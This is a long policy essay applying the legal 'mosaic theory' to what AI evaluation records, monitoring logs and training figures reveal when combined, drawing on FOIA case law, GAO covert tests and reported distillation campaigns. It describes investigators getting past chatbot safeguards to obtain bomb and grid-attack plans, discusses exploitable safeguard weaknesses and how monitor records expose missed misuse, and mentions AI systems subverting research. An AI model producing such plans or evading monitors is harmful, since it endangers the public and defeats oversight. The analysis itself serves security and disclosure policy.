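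Jameel Jaffer, a civil liberties lawyer, draws a similar line between description and argument in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010). He considers it uncontroversial that insignificant information may become significant in combination. In his view, the controversy begins when the government uses this fact to justify withholding records, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collecting information that people would otherwise keep private. Just Security quotes him describing the result as "a concentration of information in government hands".

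The third use shows the theory can also work against the government. After police tracked a suspect's car by GPS for nearly a month, the D.C. Circuit found that the combined record could reveal a full picture of the person's life, even though each trip revealed little. In this case, both the pieces and the inference drawn from them were clear. The legal scholar Orin Kerr asked how a court should decide when there are enough pieces to make a mosaic, which is the same as the missile-silo problem.

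The government replies that judges see one document while officials see "the whole picture", a phrase the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) takes from the case law. An intelligence agency may know things a judge ordinarily does not, such as which other pieces a foreign service holds. Explaining the danger in open court could also reveal the missing piece. Courts have accepted this reasoning so fully that they have given little or no weight to contrary opinions from a retired admiral, a former CIA agent and an ambassador who had written some of the disputed records.

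This is a good reason for an agency to explain itself privately, but a poor reason to give no explanation. The guide describes a case in which a district judge ordered the release of a letter from the British government, then changed his mind after reading it in private. An appeals court later ordered its release anyway. While the Supreme Court was preparing to hear the case, the requester revealed that he already had a later British letter on the same subject. Britain stopped insisting on confidentiality, and the State Department released the original. The judge had concluded from his private reading that the letter was sensitive, without learning what the requester already knew.

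### What counts as already public

The rules on public information matter especially for the unavailability premise. A requester who argues that withheld information is already public must point to a specific official disclosure that matches it. News reports and former officials' memoirs do not count. According to the Justice Department's guide, one court let the CIA withhold 180,000 pages about Guatemala despite extensive public information and speculation about the agency's part in the 1954 coup there.

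The reason for this rule is that official confirmation can show an adversary that a rumour is true. But it also lets a court uphold secrecy without finding that an adversary lacks the information. The D.C. Circuit even let the State Department classify documents that anyone could previously have requested at the National Archives. The lower court had thought it unlikely that any researcher had seen them. The requester could not prove otherwise, and the appeals court called the claim of prior disclosure speculative.

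Closer review can show that supposedly secret pieces of information were already public. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) recounts the *Washington Post*'s request for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. The dispute covered 2,000 documents, and the court took the rare step of appointing a special master to examine a sample. The Defense Department then reconsidered some of its decisions and released numerous documents. One contained the text of an Associated Press news report, which the department had not mentioned in its submissions to the court.

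### How often courts order disclosure

Perlin's own study measured how closely judges check claims under Exemption 1. It covered rulings made after Obama's December 2009 order, with every relevant case found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. Perlin scored the government's sworn statements from 0 (clearly inadequate) to 3 (clearly adequate) without looking at who had won. Statements scored low if they merely repeated the legal standard and high if they explained how a specific release would cause a specific harm.

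| Quality of the government's statement | Rulings | Upheld | Sent back or undecided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

Courts reversed the government in five of the 106 rulings. The quality of the government's statement had no statistically significant effect on the outcome, which Perlin takes as evidence that most courts rubber-stamp these claims. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support, because with only 21 clearly inadequate statements, the study could easily have missed a real difference between 76% and 85%. The 76% figure for inadequate statements is more telling, because judges in those cases could have asked for a better explanation and usually didn't.

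An earlier study by Susan Nevelow Mart and Tom Ginsburg, which Perlin cites, found that requesters won at least in part in six of 163 district court decisions in Washington between 1974 and 2012. Courts uphold agencies in about 90% of all cases under the Act, compared with 60–70% of agency decisions under other laws. Schulhofer is more positive, finding that judges have compelled the release of important national security information with "perhaps surprising frequency". The two views are compatible because a few victories can matter a great deal and agencies sometimes release records before a final ruling. Perlin excluded cases in which agencies released records voluntarily.

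These figures don't separate mosaic claims from other claims or measure how many withheld records were dangerous, and Perlin does not say that the courts reached the wrong results. But if judges uphold three-quarters of clearly inadequate explanations, their approval of a mosaic claim is weak evidence that the records would be dangerous in combination.

### Operation Mosaic

The FBI once tried to test the theory in "Operation Mosaic," which William Webster, then its director, described in a 1982 article. The D.C. Circuit's *Ryan Noah Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* recounts the exercise. FBI staff reviewed files the bureau had already released under the Act, looking for innocuous details that someone could combine with records released at other times or with a requester's personal knowledge. Webster reported that such combinations could reveal clues to the identity of FBI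 sources or the extent of an investigation, and that the effect was perhaps greatest in work on organized crime and foreign counterintelligence.

The court did not say how many files the test used, how many combinations succeeded or how long they took. In *Operation Mosaic* (2016), Jennifer Gradecki asked the FBI for records of the test and wrote that no details or results had ever become public. The bureau answered that it had no documents matching her request.

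Without those details, the test supports only the claim that some releases contained usable clues. FBI staff may also have recognised the clues because they knew the answers. A detective who knows that an informant works at a harbour will notice every mention of boats, while an outsider has no reason to pay more attention to boats than to lorries. A fairer test would give the same files to people who did not know the sources, ask them to name some, and count both their right and wrong guesses.

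The FBI also had an interest in the result. Ryan Shapiro, the historian who brought *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2018), believes the operation was partly a public relations effort to win limits on the Act, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The court ruled for the FBI without deciding whether he was right about the operation's purpose.

The D.C. Circuit reversed much of this ruling in 2019, but the dispute was over whether the FBI had searched properly for records, and the court did not assess the test or the theory either. An internal search record had listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive, and the FBI later said they were irrelevant or it had destroyed them. The court wanted to know how the bureau had reached these conclusions. It also wanted a better explanation for three files containing the words "Operation Mosaic"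 that concerned organized crime and counterintelligence, the two areas Webster had singled out.

An earlier case involving Shapiro is a better example of a mosaic claim. The law lets the FBI answer "No Records" to some requests even when it has records, because admitting they exist could do harm, such as exposing an informant. The bureau also keeps notes of its searches. If it released those notes whenever a "No Records" answer was true and withheld them whenever the answer was false, a requester could tell from a refusal that records existed, much as outsiders could identify an AI company from METR's denials about two others.

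At first the FBI withheld all such notes from investigative matters for 25 years. The court rejected that policy, and the FBI narrowed its claim to 42 "No Records" answers from a cluster of related requests, according to Midpage's *Shapiro v. United States Department* (2017). In *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the FBI's concern about a "savvy FOIA requester" understandable. Lawfare reported that he allowed the bureau to withhold the notes case by case where their release could complete a mosaic. The narrower claim was easier to believe because the judge could follow the inference from particular notes to a particular secret.

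### When assembly becomes cheap

Many mosaic claims used to be weak in practice because somebody had to find the pieces, even if they were public, and few people would read thousands of pages in the hope that two of them were connected. The court that considered the National Archives documents treated this obscurity as a form of protection. AI weakens that protection because software can read every release and compare it with the others.

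Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, argues in a thesis that agencies have not adjusted to this change. Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* reports that she is particularly concerned that requesters need not disclose their purpose. An adversary could make a series of strategic requests and use AI to combine the answers to learn how a law enforcement agency operates. Piecemeal requests like those the Army expected to notice in *Taylor* would be harder to spot if they came under many names and appeared to serve many purposes.

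Seldon reports Simmons's argument but no experiment supporting it. Even if an AI system can compare records easily, its conclusions may be wrong. Suppose a system compares every pair among 10,000 released records, about 50 million pairs, and five of them reveal something secret. If it finds all five but also wrongly flags one pair in a million, it will produce about 50 false leads, and only 9% of its findings will be real. The adversary would still have to check them all, unless a stolen internal assessment identified the five real ones.

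Faster assembly of public documents makes stealing a developer's archive less harmful but publishing new documents more dangerous. Suppose an archive contains 100 documents, 90 of which are also scattered around the internet. If analysts would need 1,000 hours to find and connect those 90, a thief who steals the archive saves 1,000 hours. If an AI agent can do the same work in an hour, the thief saves only an hour. The harm *H* from stealing those 90 documents falls almost to zero, so the unavailability premise fails for them. But publishing a 91st document becomes more dangerous, because anyone can quickly connect it to the rest.

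AI does not, however, help an outsider obtain the ten private documents, and it may make them more useful to a thief, who can use it to search everything public for details the documents explain. For example, a private list matching codenames to models could explain hundreds of published references to those codenames. AI therefore gives developers less reason to guard convenient collections of public material and more reason to guard private documents that explain it.

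AI could also make mosaic claims easier to test. Simmons recommends that agencies use AI to assess the risks of a disclosure before making it. An agency or developer could give a system all the relevant public material and ask it to infer the protected fact, then repeat the test with the disputed document added. If the system succeeded only with the document, and did so in repeated trials without many false answers, that would be good evidence that the document helps reveal the fact. If it succeeded both times, withholding the document would achieve little. If it failed both times, the document might still be risky, since a later system might succeed and an adversary might have private information that the test left out.

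### What a credible claim has to specify

A mosaic claim should identify the pieces, the inference that joins them and the adversary who could make it. The court cases vary widely in how far they did this:

| Case | Pieces | Inference | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Halperin v. CIA* | Legal fees and unspecified "small leads" | A covert transaction | Someone who has the other leads |
| *CIA v. Sims* | An institution's name and knowledge of the project | The researcher's identity | Someone who already knows the project |
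| *North Jersey* | Anything said or left unsaid at a hearing | How to avoid detection | Terrorist organizations |
| *Shapiro* (2017) | Search notes behind 42 "No Records" answers | Which answers hide real records | A requester who compares the FBI's answers |

Anyone making the claim should also establish what is already public, including unofficial information, because an adversary can use a correct news report even if the government has not confirmed it.

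Suppose a developer wants to remove the end date of a training run from a risk report, arguing that a rival could use it to estimate how much computing power the model needed. The rival would combine the date with a news report that the run used 100,000 chips and an employee's post saying when it started. If the end date shows that the run lasted 90 days, the rival can multiply 100,000 chips by 90 days and 24 hours per day to get 216 million chip-hours. The claim is credible because a reviewer can check each piece and repeat the calculation. The reviewer should then look for other evidence of the end date. If another employee had publicly celebrated the end of the run, the rival could do the same calculation without the report, and removing the date would protect almost nothing.

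## What evaluation results and capability assessments reveal

An evaluation record can range from a single percentage to thousands of pages of notes and transcripts. Whether it meets the usefulness premise depends on how much detail it contains and who obtains it. Possible adversaries include states, rival developers, and malicious users, who have ordinary accounts and want a model's help with an attack.

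### Scores

The least revealing record is a headline score, a single number for a model's performance on a test. A malicious user learns from it that the model is good, which its developer advertises anyway. States and rival developers learn roughly how far ahead the developer is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates the sensitivity of fourteen measures of AI's role in AI research, and rates scores on research-related tests as low because companies with strong results will probably publish them to attract customers and staff. Without headline scores, outside scientists could not follow the pace of progress.

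Scores by domain show what a model is good at. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models could retrieve DNA sequences for plasmids, small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use, but struggled to design a whole plasmid. A malicious user could learn from such results which steps of a project still need a human expert, but could learn the same thing by trying the model if it is on public sale. A state gains more from domain scores for an unreleased model, because they help it decide whether the weights are worth stealing. A rival developer can also learn from domain scores where it has fallen behind.

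Scientists need domain scores because an average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose a model's virology score rises from 20% to 80% while its scores in eleven other domains stay at 50%. Its average across all twelve rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

### The conditions of the test

A record of test conditions states which version of the model the evaluators used, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had and how many attempts it got. Scores can mislead scientists who don't know these details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, asked the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored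 35%, so the easier version may have hidden a real improvement.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should report evaluation results both with and without safeguards. Results with safeguards show whether the protections work, and results without them show how much harm is possible if they fail. The paper reports tests of several 2024 models on chemistry knowledge and on compliance with realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough chance of getting a correct answer to a dangerous request, about 36% for GPT-4o and at most 11% for o1.

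This is a small but real example of two records being more informative together than separately. A scientist needs both numbers to judge the risk, and a malicious user needs them to choose a model. But that user could have tried both models in an afternoon, so publishing the numbers saved them little effort.

Other test conditions are more sensitive because they describe how to make a model more capable. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools or break a task into steps. According to the AI Security Institute, the best scaffolds raised success rates on a set of software tasks by almost 40% in late 2024. The full code of a good scaffold for a dangerous task would give a malicious user or a state a better system, and would save a rival some engineering work. Without the code, scientists can still interpret a score if they know, for instance, that the model had web search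 and ten attempts, but they can't repeat the test exactly.

### Questions, transcripts and unrepaired weaknesses

A sample question shows what a test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan, and a high score would be much more worrying if they required planning.

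A single evaluation question is unlikely to help a malicious user much, but a full set with correct answers could serve as a manual. A state with its own weapons experts might already know the answers, but it could still learn from the set which steps the evaluators considered hardest. A rival could train a model on the questions to raise the model's score without making it more capable. That would ruin the test, so there is reason to keep even harmless questions secret.

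Full transcripts contain the model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning. If an answer includes working instructions for a weapon, a malicious user or state that reads the transcript gets those instructions directly. Rivals could use a large collection of transcripts to train their own models. Without transcripts, however, scientists cannot check the grading, such as whether a model failed a question because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer.

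The most dangerous records describe unrepaired weaknesses in the developer's safeguards. A malicious user could exploit these weaknesses at once, while a state might keep them secret and use them for longer. Rival developers gain the least, though they could check their own models for the same weaknesses. The records become much less useful to all of these adversaries once the developer fixes the weaknesses, unless similar ones remain.

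Scientists who cannot see the weaknesses have to trust someone else's judgement of how strong the safeguards are, though general results can replace some of the missing detail. The AI Security Institute reported that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and that its experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one of two models released six months apart as the other. Readers can learn from these findings that safeguards can improve a great deal and still fail, without learning how to defeat them.

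### Where current guidance draws the line

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, housed in the government department ISED, advises evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to disclose as much as possible by default, including a test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. They should consider withholding datasets with safety-critical contents, findings from adversarial testing that would help attackers, and test questions that developers might train on. Instead of a hazardous dataset, they can publish an account of how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

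How much an evaluator shares should also depend on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can get more under suitable controls, and the developer may need every detail of a vulnerability to fix it. The guidance also advises evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from adversarial findings before sharing them. This is the question behind the mosaic theory, but the guidance offers no procedure for answering it.

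McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give more specific instructions. STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which its creators developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what threat the test concerns
- how the evaluators built and graded it
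- how they got the model to perform at its best
- how well the model did
- how well humans or some other comparison did
- what the developer concluded

A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The standard measures only the quality of the reporting, so a full account of a bad test would score well.

STREAM calls for at least one sample question and answer from each test, but lets developers redact them. The example question asks for a laboratory protocol to alter a pathogen, with black marks hiding the pathogen, the gene and every step of the procedure. Readers can still see that the AI model had to write a long technical protocol, roughly how many words each hidden part contains, and that the question was of about average difficulty. These details let readers judge what the test demands while giving an attacker almost nothing.

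If redaction isn't enough, the developer can give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. STREAM does not penalise developers who do this for omitting the details. Readers then have to trust the independent body rather than rely on the developer alone.

STREAM gives credit only for information in the model report itself, even if the same facts are available elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have "one clear compilation of the evidence", so that nothing important is missed. They are therefore asking developers to aggregate oversight data. This saves scientists a search through many papers and would save an attacker the same search, but most of what STREAM compiles is about how good the test was.

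Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria counted in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. No single test met nearly as many criteria as the three reports combined. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria.

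None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of how evaluators elicited the model's abilities, and a statement of what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusions. Security might justify some secrecy about the first two, although redaction would often be enough. Security cannot explain the third omission, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing what would change a developer's mind.

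Google DeepMind also left out human expert scores, which readers need to judge whether a model's score is alarming. Reed and colleagues found expert scores in other publications and added them to the company's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Because the expert scores were already public, omitting them obscured the most important result without protecting any sensitive information.

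Before publishing its first trends report, the UK's AI Security Institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report combined two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The institute presented general trends without comparing particular models or developers, and withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains that the underlying findings also inform the institute's work with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. Existing British practice is therefore close to the three tiers in the Canadian advice.

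The anonymity is probably weak. Many of the charts plot results by model release date, which is public. If only one leading model came out in a particular week, a reader can guess which result belongs to it. This would be an example of assembly from releases, but it would reveal little that could help an attacker. In 2026 the AI Security Institute published cyber results for a named model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that it was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

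### What the Government Accountability Office held back

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, released the results of covert tests on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the chatbots produced plans for a vehicle bomb and the other two produced plans to attack the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each took less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards reacted every time, but investigators got past them with common techniques.

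GAO published the general type of each attack, whether the plan included a location, and the companies' responses. It withheld the prompts and the detailed instructions, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO labelled the chatbots Platforms A to D so that readers could not tell which results belonged to which chatbot. The companies could see the findings on request, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

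The instructions were the most important thing to withhold because GAO had checked the plans with experts, including a bomb squad commander. A chatbot's user may not be able to tell a working design from a convincing mistake, and an official finding that the design works would remove that doubt. GAO notes that the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots had combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Without the expert review, a leaked transcript might save an attacker only about 12 hours, since anyone willing to repeat the exercise could get a similar plan.

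The case for hiding the names is weaker. A malicious user who knew them would learn which chatbot had produced which plan, but the public report already showed that all four had produced one. Naming the chatbots would have let customers and regulators question each company about its failure. It might also have encouraged unfair comparisons, since investigators tested each chatbot only once and used different scenarios. Anthropic objected to comparing the models even without the names.

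The tests also show that scientists can't judge how dangerous a model is from its refusal rate alone, because an attacker needs only one success. GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, whose representatives said that the model had answered a third harmlessly, refused another third, and responded to others by suggesting something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied, according to FedScoop, that the investigators still "got the nefarious information that we were after".

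GAO released the report about seven months after the tests, and by then all four companies said they had improved their products. If they had fixed the specific weaknesses, the prompts would have become much less useful to attackers. It might then be safe to release some of the prompts, but the bomb designs would remain dangerous.

### What a rival developer gains

A record can also do harm without helping anyone plan an attack. A rival can use figures on computing power, training and the speed of research to learn what works and where to invest. Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment with this kind of harm in mind.

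Developing a model involves trial and error, and a rival can save money by learning how someone else's trials turned out. Suppose only one of ten training methods works, and each costs $20 million to test. Testing them in random order would take a rival 5.5 attempts on average and cost $110 million. If the rival already knows which method works, it spends $20 million and saves $90 million. If it knows only that one method fails, nine remain, the average falls to five attempts, and it saves $10 million. In this example, evidence of a success is worth nine times as much as evidence of a failure.

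Chan and colleagues consider the way a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal use and customers to be highly sensitive, because it reveals the company's resources and how productive its research is. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Chan and colleagues give a low to moderate sensitivity rating to efficiency improvements, meaning how much less computing power a company needs to reach the same score. A leading company may want to advertise its efficiency, while one that is behind may want to hide it.

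To keep such figures from competitors, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of them confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide averages. Averages give less protection when few companies contribute. If there are only two, each can calculate the other's exact figure from the average and its own.

Some of these ratings also reflect potential embarrassment to the company. Chan and colleagues rate reports of AI systems subverting a company's research as moderately to highly sensitive, both because they could reveal specific vulnerabilities and because they could undermine confidence in the company's products. Only the first reason supports the premise that such information is useful to an adversary, since bad publicity may hurt the company without helping an adversary do harm.

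A rival's progress may not harm the public. If a careful developer learns a cheaper training method from a competitor, the competitor loses money, and customers may get a better product. The harm is more serious if the information reaches a state that wants AI for weapons research or a company that skips safety tests. Developers cannot publish something only for careful rivals, so they have to consider everyone who might read it.

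### Four facts about one model

Consider an invented model called Larch. Four organisations each publish one fact about it:

| Published fact | Where it appears | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Larch scores 70% on a test of software tasks | The developer's model report | Larch is good at programming |
| A version from before the last stage of training scored 42% on the same test | An outside evaluator's report | Larch improved before release |
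| Training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in total | A disclosure to a regulator | Larch is a large model |
| The last stage took 5% of those operations | A research group's survey | The last stage was fairly small |
| All four together | Any reader's notes | The last stage added 28 points for about 10²⁵ operations |

The gain is 28 percentage points, from 42% to 70%, and it took 10²⁵ operations, or 5% of 2 × 10²⁶. A rival that has been using nearly all its computing power on earlier stages now has a good reason to move some of it to the last one.

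All four facts are public, so this inference does not depend on their being in one store. Blocking it requires withholding one of them from publication. Scientists need the 42% score because it shows that the outside evaluator tested a weaker version than the one on sale. The 5% figure matters less to them, so the developer could report it confidentially to a regulator. The rival would then know that the last stage had worked well, but not what it had cost.

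A breach of the developer's archive could reveal much more. The archive might show what tasks the developer used in the last stage, which a rival would need to know to copy that stage. It might also show that the inference is partly wrong, for example because the finished model had better tools during the test and these accounted for 12 of the 28 points. An outsider with only the four published facts could easily overestimate the value of the last stage, and would be able to correct the mistake using the evaluator's private notes.

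### Which records meet the usefulness premise

Headline scores, human comparison scores and the evidence that would change a developer's conclusions are not a security liability, because they do not significantly help anyone do harm. Domain scores are a liability mainly when the model is unreleased and a state might steal it. The case for withholding any of this information from the public is therefore weak, even when a single report collects it all.

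Evaluation results can be dangerous if stolen, even on their own, when they include descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, transcripts with working instructions, hazardous questions with their answers, or detailed methods for making a model better at dangerous tasks. Collecting them in one place makes a theft worse, because the thief could compare the weaknesses of several models and choose the easiest target.

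Figures on computing power and training are a security liability only if proliferators obtain them, and much of their value comes from being combined with other data. For example, a rival could not use Larch's 28-point gain to decide where to invest unless it also knew roughly what the gain had cost.

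## What monitoring logs and interpretability findings reveal

Evaluators choose what to test, but a monitoring log also records whatever ordinary users type, so it can contain secrets unrelated to AI.

### What a log entry contains

A typical entry begins with a prompt and the model's output. If the model reasons before it answers, the log may include that reasoning. Classifiers, which are smaller models that look for signs of misuse, add scores, and the entry also identifies the account. If a score is high enough, a human reviewer may read the exchange and record a decision. Consider an invented entry:

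| Part of the entry | Content | Who else might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A company's source code, with a request to find security flaws | Someone planning to attack the company |
| Output | Three flaws and their repairs | The same attacker, or a rival developer training a model |
| Reasoning trace | Two pages of working, including ideas the model rejected | A rival developer training a model |
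| Classifier score | 0.62 for possible cyber misuse | Someone studying the monitor |
| Account details | Name, payment card and network address | A fraudster, or a state looking for this user |
| Reviewer's decision | The customer is testing its own product, so no action | Someone studying the monitor |

The reasoning trace is especially useful to overseers. OpenAI found that current reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their traces, even when told that someone is monitoring them, so overseers may find a plan in the trace that doesn't appear in the final answer. Larger models had somewhat better control, and control worsened when models reasoned for longer.

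### Exposure of users

A single entry in a stolen log could embarrass or endanger a user. The company in the example would be at risk as soon as an attacker read the three flaws. Combining entries increases the harm, because months of one person's questions can reveal an illness or a planned resignation that no single question does, much as a month of GPS records revealed more than any one trip.

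Request metadata can identify people who are trying to hide. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company used it to trace one set of fraudulent accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Someone who stole such metadata could try to identify any user the same way.

There is already a market for users' conversations. The Hacker News reports in *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, some AI companies buy transcripts from resellers, who provide access to American models and save the conversations without their customers' knowledge. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI fed their own users' conversations into its model Claude, and that some of these conversations contained sensitive information from individuals,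 multinational companies and state-affiliated actors.

Someone who read enough of a developer's classifier scores and reviewers' decisions could learn which misuse the developer catches and which it misses, at least until the developer changed its classifiers.

### Training a rival model

The buyers of these transcripts want them for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In the original technique, from 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible output. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use the word more loosely, to mean collecting a stronger model's answers, usually through its public interface, and training the student to predict them.

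Unauthorized distillation worries safety researchers because the student model may acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. How much the student learns depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much computing power it has, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

DeepSeek faced accusations of this kind in early 2025, after it released its R1 model. Developers have since disclosed several campaigns with figures:

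| Disclosed by | Who was behind it, according to the developer | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Google | Not named | Over 100,000 requests |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 |
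| OpenAI, September 2026 | People working for Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days |

The Google figure comes from The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, and the OpenAI figures come from Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The Alibaba campaign was more than nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about 850 exchanges per account per day, far more than a person could type.

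In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The three US agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

The evidence for that last claim is thin. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. It also says Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect that model. OpenAI published no technical evidence linking its attackers to Moonshot AI.

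Nathan Lambert, who studies how developers train models, thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a new field, and that its overall effect is shrinking. The student model still needs a lot of further training, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also accepts that outputs from frontier models give a student a good start, but argues that they are not the main reason for Chinese companies' progress.

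### What a stolen log would add

No developer has said that any of these campaigns involved a stolen log. The operators described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* got what they wanted by prompting the model, and the company states that they did not "compromise a database, or gain direct access to stored user conversations".

The campaigns show that rivals value a model's outputs enough to run thousands of fake accounts to get them. This supports the premise that logs would be useful to rivals, but it weakens the premise that rivals can't get the same material elsewhere. A rival that can buy or harvest a hundred million answers has less reason to break into a database for them. LawAI, a group of legal researchers, draws a similar distinction about trade secrets. It says that ordinary outputs are available to anyone with an account, but that the case would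 be different for full, nonpublic reasoning chains.

Developers usually show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the full trace is the obvious target for a thief. Experimental results differ on how useful it is. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares student models trained on a teacher model's full reasoning traces with students trained only on its final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a small Qwen model scored 74.9% after training on the traces and 6.1% after training on answers alone. On harder problems, the scores were 44.2% and 10.4%.

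However, real distillers get more than a bare answer. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning summaries that developers already show are enough for distillation. They had a weak model expand summaries into approximate reasoning traces, then compared students trained on these with students trained on the full traces. In a test with open models, the students trained on expanded summaries did worse at first. But a serious rival would then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. After reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared. The result was similar when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

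A student model does not need perfect training examples. If it can solve a hard problem once in 200 attempts, reinforcement learning can reward that success and make it more common, but if it never succeeds, there is nothing to reward. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increased the chance of at least one success in many attempts, and approximate working seems to do this about as well as the original.

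OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, argues for protecting exact reasoning traces on cybersecurity grounds. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes the underlying experiment, in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students given exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

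The two results may be compatible. OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, and its student models seem to have learned from unexpanded summaries. Javaheri and colleagues tested only maths, on student models with at most 3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its traces secret. On this evidence, stolen traces would probably save a rival some training, perhaps more in long technical tasks than in maths, but they are not the only way to copy a model's reasoning.

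The prompts could be more useful to a rival than the traces. Lambert says that good prompts are often the hardest part of a training set to get, and that the sets used for this kind of training have contained on the order of a million prompts. A large developer's log would hold many more, written by people trying to solve real problems. A rival with a popular chatbot already has its own users' prompts, so the log would help most if the rival had few customers, or in specialised fields that its users rarely ask about.

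Logs may also contain answers that the model would refuse to give an ordinary user. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards reportedly stopped a rival from distilling its cyber skills. Logs from evaluations run without safeguards, or from customers with special permission, could contain what that rival failed to get.

Ordinary outputs lose value quickly as they age. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. After that, a stolen archive of the older model's answers would have been worth much less to MiniMax.

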